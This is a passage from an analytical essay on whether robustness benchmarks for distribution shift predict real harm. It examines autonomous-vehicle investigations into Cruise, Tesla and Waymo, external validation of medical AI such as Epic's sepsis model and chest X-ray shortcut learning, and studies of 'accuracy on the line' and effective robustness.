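This is a better example of an unfamiliar situation than the Tempe crash, since very little driving can have included a person just thrown under the vehicle by another car. Exponent's findings point to incompetence, though a bystander might have thought the taxi was competently pursuing a terrible goal, because it pulled over in an orderly way with someone underneath it. The software had misjudged what kind of collision it was in, and pulling out of traffic is a sensible response to a minor bump. This matches the kind of failure Amodei and colleagues described in 2016, in which the objective is right but mistaken beliefs lead to bad decisions.

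The taxi would probably have done well on a test of pedestrian recognition, because it had recognised pedestrians in traffic before the collision. A useful test would have had to cover how the car estimates its own condition after an impact, which ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and WILDS do not test.

The evidence about Cruise is less independent than the NTSB's. Koopman (2024) analysed the crash and its aftermath mainly from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a redacted version of Exponent's analysis, both commissioned by Cruise. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions (Smith (2024) was commenting on a preliminary version). Even so, the law firm found poor leadership at Cruise. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise's own statement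 acknowledges that one reason the state gave was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. That failure came too late to cause the injury, but it left regulators without information they needed to judge the danger of the other cars.

### Tesla in glare and fog

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, controls the car while the driver is supposed to watch the road. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it added software to detect when the cameras had a poor view. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), started investigating in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, as it reports in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

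In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect that conditions such as glare had impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla judged that an update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine incidents. NHTSA suspects that some such crashes went unreported because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying them consistently.

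This is the road case closest to the benchmarks. Fog is one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and detecting a degraded camera view is much like out-of-distribution detection. NHTSA alleges that FSD fails to detect its own degraded state and warn the driver, not that it drives badly in fog. Such detection and warning is the second thing Amodei and colleagues asked of a system under distribution shift. The case therefore supports work on detection more directly than work on accuracy.

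NHTSA is trying to find out whether glare and fog were unfamiliar to FSD. It calls such conditions relatively common on the road. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the training, validation and test data for two versions of the detection software. It also asks for the maximum distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. If Tesla has those figures, they amount to a private robustness benchmark that is more relevant than a set of degraded photographs from the internet.

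NHTSA also asks whether changes meant to reduce false alarms in poor visibility caused the system to miss more real problems. Uber faced the same trade-off when it delayed braking. This trade-off tends to be hard to see in academic benchmarks because the usual score, AUROC, summarises a detector's performance over every alarm threshold, whereas a car has to use one. Two companies could install equally good detectors and get very different crash rates by setting the thresholds differently.

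Drivers also have to act on the warnings. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla why it made these changes and whether 15 public statements are accurate, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believed that would have less reason to take over in fog.

The investigation is now an engineering analysis, the step that usually precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to answer its letter.

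NHTSA opened another case in October 2025, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which covers about 2.9 million vehicles. The agency was reviewing 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Carrier Management (2025). In six reports, a Tesla went through a red light and then crashed. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition about Tesla's robotaxis, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). It has closed an inquiry into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

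The red-light crashes illustrate the measurement claim, because a count of violations cannot show whether a car failed to detect the light or detected it and planned to continue anyway. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) that it would assess both how well FSD detects signals and how appropriately it responds. Investigators can tell which failure occurred from a car's internal records if those records show detection and planning separately.

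A crash report showing that the software was switched on also doesn't establish that the software was to blame. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) found three more deaths in federal filings but notes that redactions limit what the public can learn from them. In another fatal crash in 2026, a Tesla ran into a house and killed a woman inside. Investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which suggested that the software was not at fault (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026).

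### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has no human drivers to blame for its cars' mistakes. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*) after some of its cars had driven past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

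In November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. The Machine Record, in *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, summarises the state's reasons. Three cars had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to pass a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. The state called the taxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries.

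Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, one for cars entering closed freeway lanes and the other for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, though The Machine Record also mentions a lower count of 3,871. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes.

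Roadworks are common, but the arrangement of cones, signs and workers varies, so a car that has seen thousands of closures can still meet one unlike the rest. Waymo attributed the closed-lane entries to unusual circumstances, which doesn't establish whether the cars failed to detect the closures or detected the cones and misunderstood them. The patrol-car incident looks more like a failure of understanding, because the car tried to drive around the obstacle and so had presumably detected it. It apparently treated a deliberate roadblock as something to get past. ImageNet-C could test whether a classifier recognises a traffic cone in fog, but it doesn't test whether a system understands that a row of cones can mark a closed lane.

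These incidents also show how one fault can affect a whole fleet. One human driver misreading a closure is little evidence of how other drivers will act, but cars running the same software are likely to misread it in the same way, which is why a few incidents led to a recall of every vehicle. The usual reliability calculations, which treat failures as independent, would underestimate the chance of many cars failing at once.

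### Crashes per mile

The closed-lane incidents do not settle whether driverless taxis are more dangerous than human drivers. That takes a rate, with miles driven as the denominator. If $c$ is the number of injury crashes and $m$ the number of miles, the proportion of injury crashes that a driverless fleet avoids is

$$1 - \frac{c_{\text{driverless}}/m_{\text{driverless}}}{c_{\text{human}}/m_{\text{human}}}$$

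If the result for a fleet were 0.82, its cars would have 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. A list of incidents gives only the numerator, so a fleet with a long and alarming list could still drive far more safely than people do.

Even a rate that low would be compatible with a warning like California's. A car that drives into a closed lane without hurting anyone doesn't add to the count of injury crashes, however dangerous the mistake was. An average over all miles can also hide a serious weakness in a few of them. Suppose one mile in a thousand passes a closure, and a car is ten times as likely to crash there as elsewhere. Its overall crash rate would be less than 1% higher than if it handled closures as well as other roads. WILDS scores models on their worst domain for a similar reason. A crash rate for miles near roadworks would be a better measure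 of robustness than a rate for all miles.

Measuring the rate of a rare outcome requires very long distances. US roads see roughly one death per 80 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have only about four over 300 million miles. That is enough driving to compare injury crashes, but not to compare deaths with confidence. Uber had far less data in 2018. Its 50,000 trips around an 11.2-mile loop come to about 560,000 miles, under 1% of the distance in which one death would be expected. Its earlier record also looked harmless, because in 33 of the 37 previous crashes and incidents involving its self-driving cars, another vehicle had hit the Uber.

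Regulators still need mileage data to calculate a crash rate for Tesla. NHTSA has asked the company for its monthly mileage from July 2024 onward, broken down by driving mode. In a June 2026 letter to the agency, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and accused Tesla of promoting FSD with misleading and incomplete safety statistics. Even a correct rate for FSD would describe the software together with a supervising driver, who prevents some of its mistakes from becoming crashes, so it would not be directly comparable with a rate for driverless cars.

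### From benchmark scores to crashes

The investigations show that cars fail in ways that injure and kill people, and in several cases the evidence points to incompetence rather than a wrong goal. This is the strongest part of the accident reply, and it holds even if one accepts the objection that robust driving is simply a capability. But neither the NTSB nor NHTSA links a crash to a car's score on a robustness benchmark in its findings.

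Crash reports could not show whether higher benchmark scores prevent crashes, even if they included the scores, because investigators study only cars that crashed. They would also need the scores of cars that drove through the same glare or past the same roadworks without trouble. If those cars scored no better, the benchmark would not have measured whatever made the difference.

A higher score might also improve safety less than expected, because safety depends on other parts of the system too. In Tempe, better classification would have given the software more time, but the limits on braking would have remained and the operator would still have been distracted. If a more robust system needs help less often, its operator may also be less ready to step in, which would cancel some of the safety gain. The NTSB describes the Tempe operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency,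 in which people stop watching a machine that usually works. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

A company with a large fleet could measure the effect by testing successive versions of its software on a fixed set of unfamiliar conditions and comparing the scores with crashes per mile in those conditions. The comparison would have to allow for changes in the planner, the alerts and how closely drivers pay attention. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA requests much of the data this would need, including the numbers of correct and false detections for two versions of the visibility software. For each relevant modification, it also asks what reduction in crash rate Tesla expected and what reduction, if any, followed.

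## Medical AI tested outside the hospitals where it was built

The other half of the accident reply draws on medicine. Road investigators work backwards from a crash, while medical researchers usually take a model that its developers report to be accurate and test how much worse it does on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data. They call this external validation. It is almost the same exercise as a distribution-shift benchmark (WILDS includes a dataset for tumour detection at a new hospital), so the gap between what benchmarks measure and what happens in use is smaller for medical AI than for cars.

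External validation measures accuracy, but a less accurate model does not necessarily hurt anyone. A doctor may ignore a wrong output or act on it without injuring the patient. Researchers have often measured falls in accuracy but only occasionally measured wrong decisions. The best-known field studies document no injuries.

### A sepsis alarm at hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose medical-records software runs in more than half of US hospitals, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic built the first version with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

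*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system, who had 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where guessing would get 0.5. Epic's fact sheet had listed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

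With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the stays that involved sepsis, or 67%. About one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis. Doctors got new information from even fewer alerts, since only 183 of the flagged sepsis patients had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 flagged stays.

It is unclear how much of the shortfall came from distribution shift. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes alone. The Michigan team also excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Michigan's definition and its exclusion of late alerts could both have lowered the score even at the hospitals where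 Epic built the model.

Late alerts matter because the original model used antibiotics as predictors, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested its successor. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score rises, and the model appears to have predicted what the doctor already suspected. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers gave it only data from before patients received treatments or tests. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the original model's AUROCs at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

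Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, 7,401 of them with sepsis. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model at the same sites. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new model, so its performance did not generally drop at outside hospitals. But every site had first tuned the model on its own past patients, and these data don't show how it would have done without tuning. Alerts may also have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so any prompted by alerts would have made the model look more accurate than it was. The effect was probably not large, since recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new model arrived.

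The hospitals still needed different alarm thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to set the alarm at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%, but its AUROC would have been the same. Even with a threshold suited to each hospital, only 13 to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. As of August 2025, more than 100 health organisations were still using the original model.

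### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The sepsis studies show that performance varies between hospitals but provide less evidence about why. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, looked for a cause. They trained and tested neural networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of Indiana hospitals. The study simulated pneumonia screening and did not affect any patient's care.

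A network trained on NIH images had an AUROC of 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. One trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. Both also scored a little lower in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to rule out chance. A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had the largest drop, from 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals to 0.815 in Indiana.

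The 0.931 is misleading, though. On each hospital's images separately, the same network got 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, so it was no better at finding pneumonia in the hospitals it knew than in Indiana. It did well on the mixture because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of NIH's did, which made the hospital itself a good clue. Suppose that a share $a$ of the pneumonia images and a share $b$ of the other images come from the hospital with more pneumonia. A rule that ranks images only by hospital, with ties counting as half, then gets

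$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + a - b}{2}$$

Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the images with pneumonia and 20% of those without, so ranking images by hospital alone should give an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a ranking on their test images and got 0.861.

Networks can easily learn to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. One that the team trained to do this correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right, but it could also identify the hospital from most other regions of the image.

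The team assembled five groups of 20,000 patients to test whether the pneumonia networks used such clues. Every group had the same overall rate of pneumonia, and the groups differed only in how the cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
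| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

More uneven divisions produced networks that scored higher on the hospitals they were trained on and lower in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, but for all four uneven groups the gap between the two scores is too large to be explained by chance. Choosing a network by the usual test on held-out images would have meant picking the one with the lowest score in Indiana. This is a strong argument for testing models under shift, whatever one thinks the test measures.

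Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers accidentally set up an even more extreme version of this experiment by taking X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system using 408 COVID-19 X-rays, many cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 NIH X-rays of people without the disease. The model did well on held-out images but lost half of its predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Valencia images also did badly on outside data, even though the positive and negative images came from the same region.

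The team then edited X-rays to find out what the models based their predictions on. They swapped the left-right markers between one COVID-19 X-ray and one X-ray without the disease. This cut the predicted odds of COVID-19 about 280-fold for the first image and raised them about a million-fold for the second. Swapping random patches of the same size almost always had a smaller effect.

DeGrave and colleagues also found that some shortcuts work at new hospitals too, so external validation does not expose them. Networks could learn to tell a patient's sex, or whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back, and could still do so on images from other hospitals. If COVID-19 were more common among men at every hospital, a model could use sex to score well everywhere without detecting any disease.

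There are two ways to describe a pneumonia model that relies on hospital markers. It has lost competence, because it detects pneumonia less well at a new hospital, or it has learned the wrong target, because it still sorts images by signs of where they came from, as it did successfully in training. The model's answers fit both descriptions, as do those of the network that labels green pasture "cow" and a sepsis model that tracks doctors' suspicions. Langosco and colleagues, who demonstrated goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, acknowledge that failures of capability and failures of goal are difficult to separate in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. They studied agents that learn from reward because, for those agents, capability and goal correspond roughly to understanding how the environment works and understanding what it rewards. This difficulty weakens the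 critique as applied to classifiers, because a benchmark can hardly be faulted for not showing which failure occurred if there may be no fact of the matter. It also weakens the accident reply, because defenders cannot count these models as evidence that incompetence, rather than a wrongly learned target, endangers patients. Defenders can still say that the error matters to the patient under either description and that a test at a new hospital will often reveal it. The cases do not support the severity claim either, since a classifier with a wrong target makes no plans to reach it.

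### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google developed a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, and nurses who sent photographs away could wait up to ten weeks for a reading. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the system was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

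In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. They studied the conditions in which it was used and did not set out to measure its accuracy. They visited the clinics over eight months, as Beede (2020) describes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

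The main problem was that the system often gave no result. Google had trained it on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, MIT Technology Review reports. Those patients were told to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Slow internet connections added to the delays, and one nurse said they had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

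These rejections were a safety feature. A system that detects an unsuitable input and passes the case to a person does what Amodei and colleagues recommended in 2016, and what out-of-distribution detection benchmarks reward. In Thailand, the rejections meant that patients had to travel and miss work. Nurses were especially frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye. In response, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images and medical records before anyone had to travel. A benchmark could measure how well a system recognises bad photographs, but how much a rejection burdens a patient depends on how far away the nearest specialist is.

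The accuracy of a deep learning system for diabetic eye screening held up where researchers measured it in Thai clinics, although people often cite those clinics as a case of laboratory accuracy collapsing in the field. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national screening programme. For disease that threatened vision, the system was right 94.7% of the time. It caught 91.4% of the cases, while the retina specialists who checked its readings caught 84.8%. The study excluded people whose eyes the clinic could not photograph, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. The specialists reread every image as a safeguard, so the results also do not show what would have happened if the system had worked alone.

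### How large the drops are now

Since these studies, external validation has become common enough that reviewers can compare results across many models. The drop in performance has no typical size. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, all six models did worse on outside data, mostly by a small amount. The largest declines were often in specificity, the share of healthy people a model correctly clears. One model trained to find fractures in younger patients raised many more false alarms when tested on older ones.

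Results can vary greatly even for a single disease. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% on another hospital's images. It also lists a voice model whose AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78. A third model, based on movement or handwriting, had its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) fall from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on a language absent from its training data. Speech and handwriting differ between languages in ways that brains do not, so it makes sense that these models did worse than the brain-scan model on new data, though a few studies cannot establish the reason.

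Drops of similar size occur in psychiatry. *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis* found four studies with outside tests, and performance declined in all of them. The smallest decline was 2.3% in accuracy. In the largest, balanced accuracy fell from 78.9% to 59.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two outcomes.

*Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* found that models for this eye cancer generally did as well on outside data as on their own. One model's AUROC rose from 0.864 on its own data to 0.931 on outside data. The review suggests that the two groups of patients may have differed in how often the disease progressed. A change in score on outside data therefore doesn't by itself show that a model's skill changed, because the new patients may have been easier or harder to classify.

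It is unclear whether the problem is shrinking. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* reviews models that use scans to predict whether treatment before surgery has eliminated a tumour. Between 2019 and 2026, the models' scores rose slightly on internal tests but trended downward on external ones. The average difference is small, however. The models caught 77% of complete responses in internal tests and 73% (95% confidence interval 61 to 81%) in external ones. The reviewers rated the certainty of the internal figure as very low. Later teams may also have chosen harder external tests, which would lower the scores even if the models had improved.

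Developers have also begun to plan for distribution shift before they let a system influence care. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a trial run of a mammography system at 12 screening sites in London, which did not affect patients' treatment. The researchers monitored for shifts and adjusted the system's threshold to local conditions. *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* reports that the system caught more cancers than the first human reader, with statistically equivalent specificity. As with Epic's second model, the good result was achieved with local adjustment, so it doesn't show that the model would stay accurate without it.

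### Chatbots and the people who consult them

Language models used in care face another kind of shift, because a test question usually describes a patient's symptoms completely and in medical order, whereas a worried person may leave out the detail that matters. *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, in Science News, reports that chatbots identified medical conditions with about 95% accuracy in the laboratory but did much worse when volunteers asked them for help. The volunteers got worse results than they would have from a Google search, which the article attributes to how they wrote their prompts. A medical exam score would not have predicted this, since the chatbots' medical knowledge was the same in both cases.

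*Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (UVA Research News, October 2026) reported that even advanced language models fall short on key measures of safety and trustworthiness in medicine. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that researchers in a study led by Mount Sinai gave 20 models prepared clinical instructions and found that the models made potentially harmful choices 16.6% of the time. When the researchers added a brief safety reminder, the rate fell to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

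The Mount Sinai experiment compares prompts with and without a reminder, so it does not measure a drop under distribution shift. Its results are closer to clinical decisions than an accuracy score is, but no doctor acted on the models' choices. Where a short reminder was enough to change a model's answer, the model probably already had the knowledge to make the safer choice, so incompetence alone is a poor explanation for the original answer.

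### From wrong outputs to injured patients

It helps to write down what would have to happen for a loss of accuracy to injure patients. If a hospital uses a model on $N$ patients, the number of extra injuries due to distribution shift is roughly

$$N \times \Delta e \times d \times h$$

where $\Delta e$ is the increase in the model's error rate, $d$ is the share of the extra errors that lead to a wrong clinical decision, and $h$ is the share of those decisions that injure the patient. External validations estimate $\Delta e$. The medical half of the accident reply also needs $d$ and $h$ to be well above zero, and the studies by Wong, Zech, DeGrave, Beede and their colleagues do not estimate either one.

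The Michigan sepsis figures show why one cannot simply assume a value for $d$. The original model missed sepsis in 1,709 hospital stays, but doctors were looking for it too and probably caught some of those cases without the model. False alarms could also have caused harm if staff learned to ignore alerts, and Wong, Otles and colleagues warn of alert fatigue. They did not measure whether missed cases or false alarms left patients worse off. In Thailand, the closest thing to a wrong decision was an unnecessary referral, which nurses described but for which the published accounts give no count.

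Hardly anyone has collected the data that would settle the matter. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI or machine learning. Only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Researchers had evaluated just three by outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. With so few trials, the lack of documented injuries is little reassurance, though missing trials are not evidence of injuries either.

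Injuries from medical AI are also harder to notice than crashes. About one in ten of the sepsis patients in the 2026 study by Wong, Currey and colleagues died in hospital. If an alarm fails to sound for a patient who then dies, the death looks like any other death from sepsis. To show that the failure made a difference, researchers have to compare such patients with similar patients who had a working alarm.

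## Comparisons across models: do robustness scores measure more than general capability?

Even if robustness benchmarks concern a real danger, they may be a poor use of safety researchers' time. If models do better under distribution shift whenever they get better in general, ordinary progress will raise the scores without safety researchers' help. To check whether this happens, researchers have tested many models and compared each one's score under shift with its score on ordinary tests.

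### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, took pairs of datasets in which one is a shifted counterpart of the other. For each pair, they trained many kinds of model on the first dataset, tested every model on fresh examples from both, and plotted one accuracy against the other. The experiments covered more than 3,000 models. Existing theory would allow two models with equal ordinary accuracy to do very differently under shift. In many of the pairs they hardly differed, and the points lay close to a line:

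$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. It stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% counts as a bigger step than going from 50% to 51%.

The line accounts for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models tested on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected using the original ImageNet procedure. It accounts for 98.4% on the satellite images in WILDS and 99.0% on a set of small photographs (CIFAR-10) with artificial fog. Tuning a network differently, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line but not off it. Even nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training examples, lay on the line.

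Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this might happen. Picture two classes as round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, each with spread $\sigma$. The shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and pushes $\mu$ a distance $r$ in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

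$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}})\right| \le \frac{r}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

The right-hand side shrinks as $d$ grows, because in many dimensions a random push is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the direction the classifier relies on. The result no longer holds if an adversary picks the direction after seeing the classifier.

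### Robustness beyond the trend

When ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy this closely, a higher score on shifted data is no evidence that anyone has made a model more robust in particular. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already proposed a measure that allows for this. Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy that the trend among standard models predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

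$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f))$$

The accuracies in this example are Taori and colleagues' own, and the trend values are invented to complete it.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted by the trend | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 68% | +7 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 78% | −2 points |

Model B does better on the shifted test, but not by as much as its ordinary accuracy would predict. Model A's developers found a source of robustness that ordinary progress would not have supplied. Model B is still the better choice for use in the shifted conditions.

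A model's effective robustness can also rise while its accuracy falls. Miller and colleagues point out that replacing some of a classifier's answers with random guesses can lift it above the trend while lowering its accuracy on both the standard and shifted test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method causes, and want both effective and relative robustness to be positive.

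Few methods managed this. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which had some feature meant to make them robust. On ImageNetV2, most of these features added little or no robustness beyond the trend. Training on far more data sometimes helped, but by at most about two points among the more accurate models, and one network trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the trend. Several models beat the trend on artificial corruptions like those in ImageNet-C, but this correlated only weakly (0.24) with beating it on ImageNetV2. Methods did better on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. One network trained to resist attacks beat the trend there by 22.7 points and the version without that training by 5.7.

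Researchers still disagree about how to make the correction. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines "effective robustness" as shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy. Two models on the invented trend above would get 0.85 and 0.87, so a model can score higher on this ratio merely by being more accurate. The same study also compares models at matched ordinary accuracy, which avoids the problem. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for software that predicts how road users will move, reports two scores, one comparing a model with a naive predictor and the other comparing it with a counterpart trained without the shift. On the second score alone, a weak predictor would look more robust than it is, because it has little accuracy to lose.

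### Where better models do worse

Accuracy on the line has exceptions, including important medical ones. In the WILDS tissue data, models that were all 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new one. A hospital could learn almost nothing from ordinary accuracy about which of these models to buy. Miller and colleagues also found a poor fit for CIFAR-10 photographs with random noise ($R^2$ of 0.44), although $R^2$ rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the photographs. Pretraining on ImageNet put models on a different line for wildlife camera images but left them on the same line for satellite images.

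Even a strong correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy can hide opposite trends within the test data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from several sources and tested them on 71,433 images from another source. The overall correlation was 0.86. They then used an algorithm to search for a large group of images on which the correlation was as negative as possible. It found 55,000 images, most of the test set, with a correlation of −0.60. Models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to be less accurate on these images.

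The team chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another, which makes it less likely that the search found the reversal by chance. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the images that models most often got wrong had correlations near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The models that improved overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining around the lungs. The algorithm found such a group covering about half of a test set of online comments, but only 6% of a set of sketches.

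The likely cause is a cue that helps in training and misleads elsewhere, such as the hospital markers in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that benchmarks with a neat line leave out the harmful shifts they are supposed to test. If so, the line partly reflects which test sets researchers have built. *ODP-Bench* (2025) similarly finds that current methods for predicting a model's performance under shift fail where misleading cues are strong.

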